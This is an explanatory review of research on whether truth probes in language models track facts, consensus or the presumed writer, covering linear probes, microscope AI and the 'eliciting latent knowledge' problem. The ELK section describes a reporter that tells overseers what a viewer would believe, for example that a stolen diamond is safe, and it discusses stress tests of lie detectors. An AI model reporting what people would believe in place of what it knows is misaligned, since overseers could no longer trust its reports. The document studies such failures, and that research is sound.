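# Whether text-trained language models encode the world or human beliefs about it

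## The question, and what a probe and a truth direction are

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. Researchers can train a small classifier to tell whether many plain statements are true, using only the numbers inside such a network. They disagree about what the classifier detects. The network learned only from text, and people write down their mistakes along with their knowledge. The classifier might therefore be detecting how the world is, what most people have written about it, or what the author of the passage would say next.

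The sentence "If you crack your knuckles, you will get arthritis" is false, but many people believe it. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) uses it as the example of an imitative falsehood, a myth that a model can pick up from its training text. Suppose a researcher feeds the sentence to a model and looks at the internal signal. If the signal follows the facts, it should come out "false". If it follows the bulk of the text, it should come out "true", provided that most writing about knuckles repeats the myth. If it follows the presumed author, the result depends on whether the passage seems to be written by a grandparent or a rheumatologist. All three possibilities give the same result on "The city of Baghdad is in China", so high accuracy on easy statements like this does little to distinguish them.

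### From next-word prediction to a truth direction

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the beginning of a passage, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this an enormous number of times. This procedure doesn't reward truth as such. If a passage is by someone who believes that cracking knuckles harms the joints, the best continuation of "cracking your knuckles gives you" is "arthritis". *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that a model that imitates people may learn their misconceptions, but says it may also form internal representations related to truth, because truth is useful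 for many tasks.

A language model represents text internally as activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description, in which each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in current models, and each layer then computes new vectors from those of the layer before. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token of a statement. In these models, a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last vector can reflect the whole statement.

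A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector and predicts a property of the input, here whether it is true or false. The researcher trains the probe on labelled statements without changing the language model. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, this draws a flat boundary through the space of possible activations, with true statements on one side and false ones on the other. The truth direction is perpendicular to that boundary. Bao and colleagues found that some models lack a consistent truth direction and that more capable models tend to have one.

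A toy model with two activations, *a* and *b*, shows the arithmetic. The statements below and the method for building the probe come from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), but the activations are invented.

| Statement | Activations (*a*, *b*) | Score 2*a* + *b* | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four (true) | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine" (true) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 0.90 |
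| The city of Baghdad is in China (false) | (−0.9, −0.7) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| The city of Denver is in Vietnam (false) | (−1.1, −0.3) | −2.5 | 0.08 |

The truth direction θ is the average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Here the averages are (1.0, 0.5) and (−1.0, −0.5), so θ = (2.0, 1.0). A statement's score is θ · x = 2*a* + *b*, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score into a probability. The probe classifies all four statements correctly.

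If *a* rises with the number of writers who assert a claim and *b* rises when the claim fits the facts, the knuckle myth lands at (1.0, −0.5) and scores 1.5, so the probe assigns it a 0.82 probability of being true. If the two roles are swapped, the myth lands at (−1.0, 0.5) and the probability is 0.18. The training statements, the truth direction and the perfect accuracy are the same in both cases, because the widely asserted statements among those four are also the true ones.

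A probe can also find something that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster whose uncle is wrong about every stock. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions. The paper takes three conditions from the philosophical literature for saying that a pattern of activations represents truth: the pattern carries information about truth, the model uses it to do its task, and the pattern can be wrong. Given the third condition, a truth direction can still represent truth even if it is sometimes wrong.

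### Three hypotheses

The truth hypothesis is that a truth direction follows how the world is, even where people are wrong. If so, the model can still be ignorant, since no amount of reading settles every question, but we should not expect its errors to fall wherever human errors do. The consensus hypothesis is that a truth direction follows what most text, or most trusted text, asserts. The writer hypothesis is that it follows what the writer the model is imitating would assert. These hypotheses are partly compatible, because a network with thousands of activations has room for several directions, and a probe might find a blend of them, as in the toy model.

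The phrase "most text, or most trusted text" in the consensus hypothesis combines two very different things, the corpus majority and expert consensus. The corpus majority is the most frequent answer to a question in the training text. Expert consensus is what specialists in a field agree on at a given date, and it can differ from both the corpus majority and the truth. A popular misconception is a false statement that many people believe and that therefore appears often in text, but it may not be the corpus majority. For example, the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may appear more often in lists of debunked myths than as a sincere assertion. A true sentence can also mention a myth. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a paper on cleaning up truthfulness benchmarks, includes this example about ostriches burying their heads: "ostriches don't hide this way, though people often assume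 otherwise." Testing the consensus hypothesis on a familiar myth therefore requires first finding out whether the training text more often asserts the myth or denies it.

The clearest basis for the writer hypothesis is *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi et al., 2023). Joshi and colleagues assume that training text comes from many agents, each with beliefs and a style, and that groups of these agents share a persona. One of their agents is the BBC, which believes that COVID vaccines are safe and writes formally. They argue that a model infers the persona from context and represents it in its activations, because knowing the persona helps to predict the rest of the passage. They treat it as a separate question whether a "truthful persona" amounts to actual truth or only to the surface marks of truthful text.

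Two experiments from 2026 point to different answers about how far the signal moves with the role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used general yes/no questions to find a factuality direction in Google's Gemma 3 model, then replayed ready-made conversations to the model. In one conversation, the model's scripted lines dwell on the spiritual power of chakras and end with the model describing itself as a god. By the end, the factual and non-factual answers to questions on the conversation's topic had swapped places along the direction, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were.

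In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found a much smaller effect. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and probed it on era-believed statements, which are false claims that people of the period accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement sits at 0 and the average true one at 1, further training on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. The role still had some influence, because claims the figure would have accepted scored higher than equally false claims the figure would have rejected. But a pure writer hypothesis looks too strong for either result, since much of the signal in both experiments stayed the same when the speaker changed.

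### Which statements can tell the hypotheses apart

Sturgeon and colleagues sort their statements by whether the claim is true today and whether the persona endorses it. Replacing the persona's endorsement with general belief, and adding a row for what nobody knows, shows where the hypotheses differ.

| Statement type | Example | Truth hypothesis | Consensus hypothesis | Writer hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
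| True and believed | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four | True | True | True for nearly any writer |
| True and widely disbelieved | The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon | True | False if most text repeats the myth; true if trusted text decides | False for a believer in the myth, true for an astronomer |
| False and believed | Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis | False | True if most text repeats the myth; false if trusted text decides | True for a believer in the myth, false for a rheumatologist |
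| False and disbelieved | The city of Baghdad is in China | False | False | False for nearly any writer |
| True and not yet known to anyone | The correct cause of a disease that medicine cannot explain | True, if the training text holds enough clues | No clear reading, or false where experts assume something else | Whatever that writer would guess |

Statements on which belief and fact agree cannot show whether a probe tracks truth or human belief. Researchers like to train probes on such statements because nobody disputes the labels. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and they concede that this leaves truth entangled with "commonly believed" and with what educated people believe. They could rule out a simpler explanation, that the probe detects probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country name is "France", which makes the sentence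 false. Across their negated city statements, truth and text probability correlate at −0.63 in Llama-2-70B, so a detector of probable text would do badly there. A detector of consensus could still do well, because people who know where Paris is also agree about where it is not.

Misconceptions work better because they separate the truth hypothesis from the corpus-majority hypothesis, as long as most of the corpus repeats the myth. They don't separate truth from expert consensus, since a researcher who labels the knuckle claim "false" is relying on the medical literature. Levinstein and Herrmann make the general point that a probe learns to predict the label, and the label matches the truth only where the people who wrote it were right. They list "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X" among the properties that would pass the usual tests, and these are close to the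 consensus and writer hypotheses. Refining the data can eliminate some candidates, but eliminating all of them would require statements that nobody can label with confidence. Even some existing labels are doubtful. One dataset they worked with includes the claim that humans have five senses, which they call "not unambiguously true".

A researcher can isolate the writer by keeping the question fixed and changing the speaker. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does this with 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including astrologers, a character from Orwell's *1984* and people from earlier periods. The dataset keeps a question only if the model's ordinary assistant answers it correctly and the persona clearly does not. This separates truth from the persona's opinion but not from the assistant's, because the assistant is correct on every question in the dataset.

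Only the last row tests the truth hypothesis against the best expert opinion, but researchers can label a statement in that row only after someone has made the discovery, and the statement then no longer belongs there. The same problem applies to false statements that all experts believe today, which researchers can label only after someone corrects them. Old errors are easy to label, but a current model has been trained on the corrections, so for that model the aether is simply something false that people disbelieve. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose training text stops before the correction.

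Methods that use no labels face the same difficulty. Burns and colleagues search for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to 1, as truth requires. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that many other properties also meet this requirement. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, is also exactly 1. The same holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed". So consistency rules out some alternatives to truth, but not the most important ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of working on hard ones. On a set of political claims, most of these methods picked up a claim's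 political leaning instead of its accuracy. The researchers could see this because they had labels, and they warn that such a failure can go unnoticed where labels don't exist.

### Microscope AI

This question matters for a proposal called microscope AI, which is to train a model on a large body of data and then learn from its internals instead of letting it act. The proposal came from Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team studying the inner workings of neural networks. Evan Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that the wording was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

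The idea is attractive partly for its safety. An agent that pursues goals in the world can do damage, whereas a microscope only gives people, or some automated process, better information to act on. A microscope also differs from an oracle, a system built to answer questions. In Olah's comparison with Google Translate, which Hubinger reports, an oracle is the translation service itself, while a microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. Olah expected agents to outcompete microscopes and was betting mostly on other uses of the research. The idea also depends on people being able to understand what they find, and Olah guessed that the concepts inside models would become increasingly alien beyond roughly human-level performance.

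Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count several studies as early versions of microscope AI, and two of them show why the question matters for language models. In one, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to top grandmasters. In the other, researchers used a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions to find out how facial features affect those decisions. Because this network learned from judges' decisions, we can use it to learn about judges, but not to find out which defendants were guilty.

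A language model learned from writers' sentences. If the consensus hypothesis fully explains its truth direction, that direction encodes knowledge about writers, and a scientist who reads it on an open question learns the state of the literature. On the writer hypothesis, the scientist gets the guess of an imagined author. Microscope AI, applied to a truth direction, can yield new science only if the truth hypothesis holds for at least some questions that the literature has left open or got wrong. A signal that favoured the right answer somewhat more often than specialists do, even in a single field, would help scientists choose which experiments to run.

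## Theoretical arguments about what predicting text teaches a model

### The route from the world to the model

Facts reach a language model indirectly. A person observes part of what happens in the world, forms a belief about it, and writes a sentence. Training then adjusts the network to predict that sentence. In the chain below, each arrow means "influences".

world (W) → writers' observations and beliefs (B) → text (T) → model (M)

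A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit for any such chain. If the world influences the model only through the text, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. A yes/no question with two equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, so a text that settles the question carries one bit about it. The inequality means the model can contain no more information about the world than its training text does. For example, if a coin toss left no trace in anything anyone wrote, the model can only guess how the coin landed.

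The limit depends on the whole text, though, not on what any one writer believes. A doctor who sees three cases of a rare disease may notice nothing unusual, but two hundred case reports by different doctors can contain a pattern that none of them knows about, and the inequality allows a model to learn it.

The limit applies to everything that goes into the model, including the ratings and automatically checked exercises that companies use in later training. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that more computation can make more of the information in the inputs usable but cannot increase the total.

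The usable part of the information can still grow a great deal. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out every winning chess strategy from the rules, so by these measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing in going from the bare rules to superhuman play. The paper proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Recognisable objects emerge and move across the grid, and a limited observer benefits from learning how they behave, although the rules don't describe these objects.

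A model could work out consequences of its text that no writer has drawn. A new mathematical proof, for example, requires no new observation. But the melting point of a compound that nobody has made may or may not follow from what chemists have published, and if it doesn't, computation alone can't supply it.

Some text also depends very little on anyone's beliefs. A weather station's log records 4.1 °C whether or not its keeper thinks the winters are getting warmer, and a program's output depends on the code and the input, whatever the programmer expected. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) lists the results sections of scientific papers and news reports of what happened on a particular day. It also describes a list that pairs passages of text with their hashes, the scrambled codes that a standard procedure computes from them. Anyone can produce such a pair instantly,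 but predicting the passage from its hash requires breaking the procedure.

This kind of text has its own distortions, since instruments drift and researchers choose which tables to publish. Yudkowsky also doesn't estimate how much of a typical training corpus consists of it. But it does give a model evidence that can contradict people's opinions. Suppose many nurses write that emergency rooms fill up at full moon, but admission logs show no such rise. To predict both kinds of text well, a network needs the real admission rate for the logs and the nurses' belief for their posts.

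### What many writers know together

The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, from 1785, shows how much pooling can add. Suppose 101 writers each answer a yes/no question, independently of one another, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are:

P = Σ C(101, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101, ≈ 0.979.

The table compares this case with others. The last column applies when "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and the reader knows how accurate the writers are.

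| Writers | Chance that the majority is right | Bits their answers carry about the truth |
|---|---|---|
| One writer, right 60% of the time | 60% | 0.03 |
| 101 independent writers, each right 60% of the time | 97.9% | 0.92 |
| 101 independent writers, each right 40% of the time | 2.1% | 0.92 |
| 101 writers who all copy one source that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 0.03 |

When each writer is right only 40% of the time, the majority is nearly always wrong, but the text carries as much information as it would if each writer were right 60% of the time. A reader who knows that these writers tend to be wrong can reverse the majority's verdict.

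The difficulty is knowing how accurate the writers are. If 60 writers say "yes" and 41 say "no", the true answer could be "yes" with writers who are right 60% of the time, or "no" with writers who are right 40% of the time. Both possibilities fit the count equally well, so a reader who considers the two accuracy rates equally likely learns nothing about the answer from it. Evidence about the writers has to come from elsewhere, such as admission logs or other questions on which the same people's answers can be checked. The same corpus could therefore support a model that follows the majority or one that follows the truth, depending on whether the network has learned which writers are reliable on which questions.

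Copying does more damage than low accuracy because it removes information. If all 101 writers repeat one textbook, the text contains only one opinion, however many copies there are. Partial copying also lowers the majority's accuracy. If 20 of the 101 repeat a source that is right 60% of the time and the other 81 judge for themselves, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to about 73%. With 40 copiers it falls to 60%, the same as the source's own accuracy.

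Much writing about the knuckle myth is presumably of this kind, since few people who repeat it have examined any joints. Pooling should therefore help most where many people observe something for themselves, and least where a whole field relies on the same few measurements, which is common in specialised science.

### The case that prediction rewards modelling the world

The argument that training on text produces a model of the facts runs roughly as follows.

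1. Training rewards correct prediction of the next token, whatever caused that token.
2. Facts are among the causes. Yudkowsky cites a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that cast it as a shadow.
3. One fact affects many passages, including passages by writers who disagree about it. A network can save effort by representing the fact once and each writer's departure from it separately.
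4. Predicting a mistake does not require making it.
5. Training finds networks that work this way.

*The Persona Selection Model*, an essay by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example of how facts help prediction. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution, a network that can multiply will predict the rest much better than one that has only seen similar-looking problems. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim about mistakes with an actress who knows someone so well that she can reproduce that person's errors on stage, without necessarily being as prone to error herself.

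The argument from economy fails for some widely shared myths, which are the kind of case this debate is about. When writers disagree about a sum, the right answer is the natural starting point for predicting all their answers. But a network can store a myth alone, without predicting the text any worse, if nearly everyone repeats it and nothing else in the corpus depends on the fact. Researchers have tested this by training small models on known mixtures of true and false text. In theory, a widespread falsehood is easiest to detect when the fact also shows up elsewhere, such as in logs, failed predictions or complaints from people who acted on the falsehood.

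Training may not actually find such networks. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that it draws a conclusion about the networks from what it proves about the task. The hash example supports their objection. In principle, training rewards a network for breaking hash procedures, but that does not make the problem tractable for the network, and Yudkowsky agrees that GPT models will not factor large numbers either. The essay establishes that the reward for better prediction continues past the level of the people who wrote the text, but not which facts a given network has learned to represent.

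Even a network that represents the facts well might have no direction in its activations that separates true sentences from false ones. It could use the real admission rate to predict a hospital log without ever comparing that rate with a nurse's post claiming that admissions rise at the full moon. To have a truth direction, the network must also compare the sentence it is processing with the facts it represents, and training on prediction rewards this only when the truth of one sentence helps to predict the next.

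### The case that prediction rewards modelling writers

The opposing argument starts from the same training procedure.

1. People wrote most of the text, and what a person writes depends on what that person believes and wants to say.
2. Where belief and fact come apart, the token that earns the reward is the one that fits the belief.
3. The network never acts on the world or checks a sentence against it, so nothing in training penalises a falsehood that writers repeat consistently.
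4. A network can therefore predict well by representing what writers would assert, and a separate representation of the facts adds little.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, draw on developmental psychology to argue that language models are technologies of transmission, like writing, print and libraries. Transmission passes a representation faithfully from one person to another, whether or not it fits the world. Truth-seeking processes, such as perception and the building of causal theories, instead produce representations of the external world that new evidence can overturn. Children do both. When they learn by transmission, they sometimes copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that plainly have no effect, which psychologists call overimitation. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argue that a language model's training objective has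 no equivalent of perception or theory-building.

Yiu and colleagues tested the related difference between imitation and innovation by asking which object could stand in for a missing tool. For example, someone who needs to draw a circle without a compass should choose a round-bottomed teapot over a ruler, even though a ruler is more closely associated with a compass. Children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. GPT-4 chose it 76% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 58% and an older OpenAI model 9%. These models date from 2023, and even then the steep rise from the oldest to the newest fit poorly with the idea that text cannot teach this skill. The test measured tool choice, so it is only indirect evidence of what the models represented as true.

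One reply uses the paper's own description of truth-seeking as reconstructing the structure of the world from the data it produces. Text is also such data, though third-hand, and it includes reports of many experiments that other people carried out. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that the argument confuses levels of description. At the level where a language model is a predictor of tokens, a human brain is a predictor of sensations, but it doesn't follow that people have no idea what is true. Knowing a network's training objective isn't enough to know what the network has learned in order to meet it.

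These replies leave part of the argument unanswered. When the text fits two explanations equally well, a network trained only on text has no way to choose between them, whereas a child can poke an object and see what happens. This is another application of the data-processing inequality, here to a learner that cannot collect its own data.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that knowledge accumulates only if someone also recognises how a new solution improves on the old one and can explain it to others. With microscope AI, people could do the recognising and explaining, provided the network contains something new.

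Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, widen the comparison to markets, bureaucracies and elections. A market price summarizes the knowledge of many buyers and sellers in one number, which people can use without understanding the whole economy. The researchers see large models as similar summaries of human culture. Such summaries lose detail, and they tend to be most accurate on what is common in the training data and least accurate on what is rare or new. Farrell and colleagues also write that these systems "have no conception of truth and falsity", and give this as the reason models make things up.

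That last claim goes further than the evidence for it. Fabricated answers show that truth does not fully control what a model writes, but the network could still represent what is true, and probes do separate many true statements from false ones. The price analogy also fits more than one of the hypotheses. A price can reflect information that no single trader has, and Farrell and colleagues expect that models could reveal patterns "invisible to any particular human". But they note that prices may leave out costs that no trader bears, such as the harm from carbon emissions. A summary of culture would similarly leave out whatever no writer had reason to record.

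A third version concerns the speaker. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as role play "all the way down". The paper treats the network as a simulator that can produce many characters but has no beliefs of its own, and illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot just produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user has it generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object, because it never picked one at the start. If truth works the same way in the model, a probe can find only the opinion of whichever character is speaking.

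Another example from Shanahan and colleagues fits that account less well. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model now states that France are the champions. They describe this as role play of a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. But no change of character would reliably produce the right answer, because the network doesn't contain the information. This limit is in the simulator, as are the facts that let its knowledgeable characters answer correctly. A simulator can therefore contain facts that its characters share, even if it lacks beliefs in the full sense.

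Marks and colleagues develop this distinction between the simulator and its characters. In their persona selection model, the network first learns to simulate many personas found in its training text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to. They compare the network to an author. If a character in a story states that water boils at 50 °C, the author may know better and intend the mistake, or may believe it too. Only an author who intends the mistake has to keep track of the real boiling point separately from the character's belief.

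The persona view does not by itself favour the writer hypothesis, because a network could represent both the facts and what the current speaker believes.

Some evidence in the essay shows how far a persona can affect a model's factual output. After researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, it also began writing that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. This result is about what the model writes, and does not show whether the number 50 was still active inside the network, like the real boiling point in the author's mind.

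Another experiment suggests that a finished chatbot's predictions can reflect its preferences as well as facts about the world. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem (heads), which the model tends to prefer, and a request for help with mass poisoning (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability in most versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about a coin, even though the prediction was part of the user's message. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and this is one of the results that are hard to explain if the model is simply a neutral author writing a separate character.

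### Direct translators and human simulators

An older thought experiment shows why labelled examples can't easily show whether a model encodes the world or human beliefs about it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. To do this well, it has to represent what will really happen in the room, including any tampering with the camera. The owners want to know whether the diamond is safe, so they train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. They train it on easy cases, where people can tell what happened from the video and the planned actions.

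Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the predictor's own variables for the position of the diamond and converts them into human terms, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. In easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same error on the training data. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

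Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator an advantage over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get ten of them wrong. The direct translator's answers differ from those ten labels, while the human simulator reproduces them and scores perfectly. More careful labelling can eliminate this advantage, but it can never give the direct translator the higher score. Training might still produce the direct translator if it were simpler to learn, and much of the later debate is about whether it is.

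A truth probe trained on labelled statements closely resembles the reporter. A probe that follows the facts corresponds to the direct translator, and one that follows human belief corresponds to the human simulator. Unlike the reporter, a linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can read off what a person would believe only if the network has already computed it. The predictor in the vault may not have needed to model its owners, but a language model is trained to predict what people write, so it probably already contains the human simulator or a good part of it.

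*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example of a model that tells users whatever they are most likely to believe. A user asks for a superintelligent insight, and the model replies that all problems are the fault of the user's outgroup. A scientist seeking new knowledge would get a more respectable answer, but it too would reflect the scientist's own prejudices.

Simple repairs tend to fail. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend strongly on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human viewer would consider possible. Its answers then depend on the internal state but are no more honest.

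Collin Burns, first author of the label-free probing paper, is more hopeful. Burns argues that a network may represent both whether a statement is true and whether a typical person would call it true, because both help predict many kinds of text. Computing what Bill Gates would think of every sentence would help little unless the passage involves him. If a network consistently computes only a few truth-like features, researchers could search for all of them, for example by finding one and then looking for others that do not correlate with it. Choosing the right one would then take perhaps one to three bits of information. Even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be little compared with labelling every hard question.

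Burns also proposed a way to tell the feature for human belief from the feature for the model's own view. On questions that no human can answer, the first should be near 50/50, while the second should strongly favor one answer if the model knows it. This test works only if the model has the second feature. Burns guessed in 2022 that the models of the time might represent only what a human would call true, but expected far more capable successors to have the other feature too. Burns reasoned that a strong predictor, shown a series of correct answers to questions beyond human ability, should predict another correct answer. But ordinary training text contains hardly any such series, so the feature would have to arise as a by-product of learning to judge answers to easier questions.

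The search can also find the wrong feature. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, from Google DeepMind, proves Levinstein and Herrmann's objection to the consistency test in general form and describes experiments in which label-free methods found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. The counting argument concerns the features that a network actually computes, not all mathematically possible ones, so the proof is less of a problem for Burns than it may seem. The experiments are more serious because they show that the candidates can include features unrelated to truth or belief.

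Confidence is an imperfect guide too. A feature that tracks an overconfident pundit's views would also give firm answers to open questions, and where experts are confidently wrong, the feature for human belief will be just as firm as the feature for truth. Researchers could still start with questions that were open when the model's training text ended and that experiments have since settled. They could use these to find a candidate truth feature and check whether its confident answers were right more often than specialists' guesses. They could then read the same feature on questions where specialists believe they already know the answer, and look for disagreements with them.

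## Studies that find truth directions in trained models

The first influential studies of truth directions date from 2022 and 2023, and much later work reuses their methods and often their test sentences. These studies established that something inside a language model separates simple true statements from simple false ones. Since then, researchers have mostly disputed what it is.

### A classifier trained on labelled statements

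Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, began by arguing that a model needs some internal mark of which sentences are false to predict well what follows them. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about the other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later traced one way such a mark can form during training. The argument from prediction, like the argument from economy, does not cover myths that nobody corrects.

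Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they turned entries from a reference table into true sentences, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false ones by substituting a value from a different row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each statement to a language model, recorded the 4,096 activations of one layer at the end of the statement, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the statement was true. They did this for two Meta models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, each with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings).

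Azaria and Mitchell always tested the classifier on a topic it had not trained on, so it could not succeed on cities by memorising facts about cities. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama 2 it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, and they suspect that the training text contains less about elements. When they asked OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it got only 54% right, so its activations held information that its answers did not reflect. They also checked whether the classifier could fit arbitrary labels. With randomly shuffled labels it reached only 62.5% accuracy on its own training data, against 86.4% with the real ones.

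The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. Its accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and it rated about 70% of the sentences as true when slightly under half were. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may rate any sentence that seems plausible as true.

One of their examples shows that the classifier was not measuring how likely a string of words is. OPT-6.7b assigns "The Earth is flat" a text probability of about 5 in 10 million and "The world is round and rotates" only about 3 in 100 billion, but the classifier scored the flat Earth 0.03 and the round one 0.62. The example does not separate truth from popular belief, though. Most people who write about a flat Earth presumably reject the idea, so a classifier that followed majority opinion would give the same scores.

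Researchers still use this classifier. *LUMOS* (2026) attaches each of four answer choices to a question, uses the classifier to score all four, and treats the highest-scoring choice as what the model knows. Others doubt that the scores reflect stable knowledge. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies the same design to altered versions of familiar true/false statements and concludes in its subtitle that truthfulness representations "rely on superficial resemblance".

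### Differences in means and causal tests

Marks and Tegmark replaced the neural network with subtraction, as in the toy example with two activations, but subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They avoided logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, because it can miss the truth direction. Logistic regression finds the boundary that keeps true and false statements furthest apart. If another feature overlaps with truth in activation space, it tilts the boundary to reduce the interference. The tilted boundary may classify well, but the direction perpendicular to it is no longer the truth direction. Subtracting the averages avoids this problem when the other feature is equally common among true and false statements.

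Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred between very different kinds of statement. In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") was more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70B model both did so along the same direction. They take this as a sign that larger models represent truth more abstractly.

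High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the direction, so they also intervened in the model's computation. Each of their prompts contains a statement followed by "This statement is:", and the model supplies TRUE or FALSE. To find where to intervene, they ran the model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and stored its activations. They then ran it on the same sentence about Chicago, replacing one activation vector at a time with the stored one. Replacing the vectors at the city's name pushed the answer towards TRUE. So did replacing those at the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model seems to store a summary of the whole sentence.

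They then added the truth direction to the activations at that place while the model read false statements about Spanish words. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the size of the effect is

effect = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, and adding the direction raises D for the false statements to 0.2. The effect is (0.2 + 0.6) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.8, so adding the direction moves the model 80% of the way to treating false statements as true. The table gives some effects measured in Llama-2-13B. For the last column, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the direction from true statements.

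| Text used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| City locations | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| City locations and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

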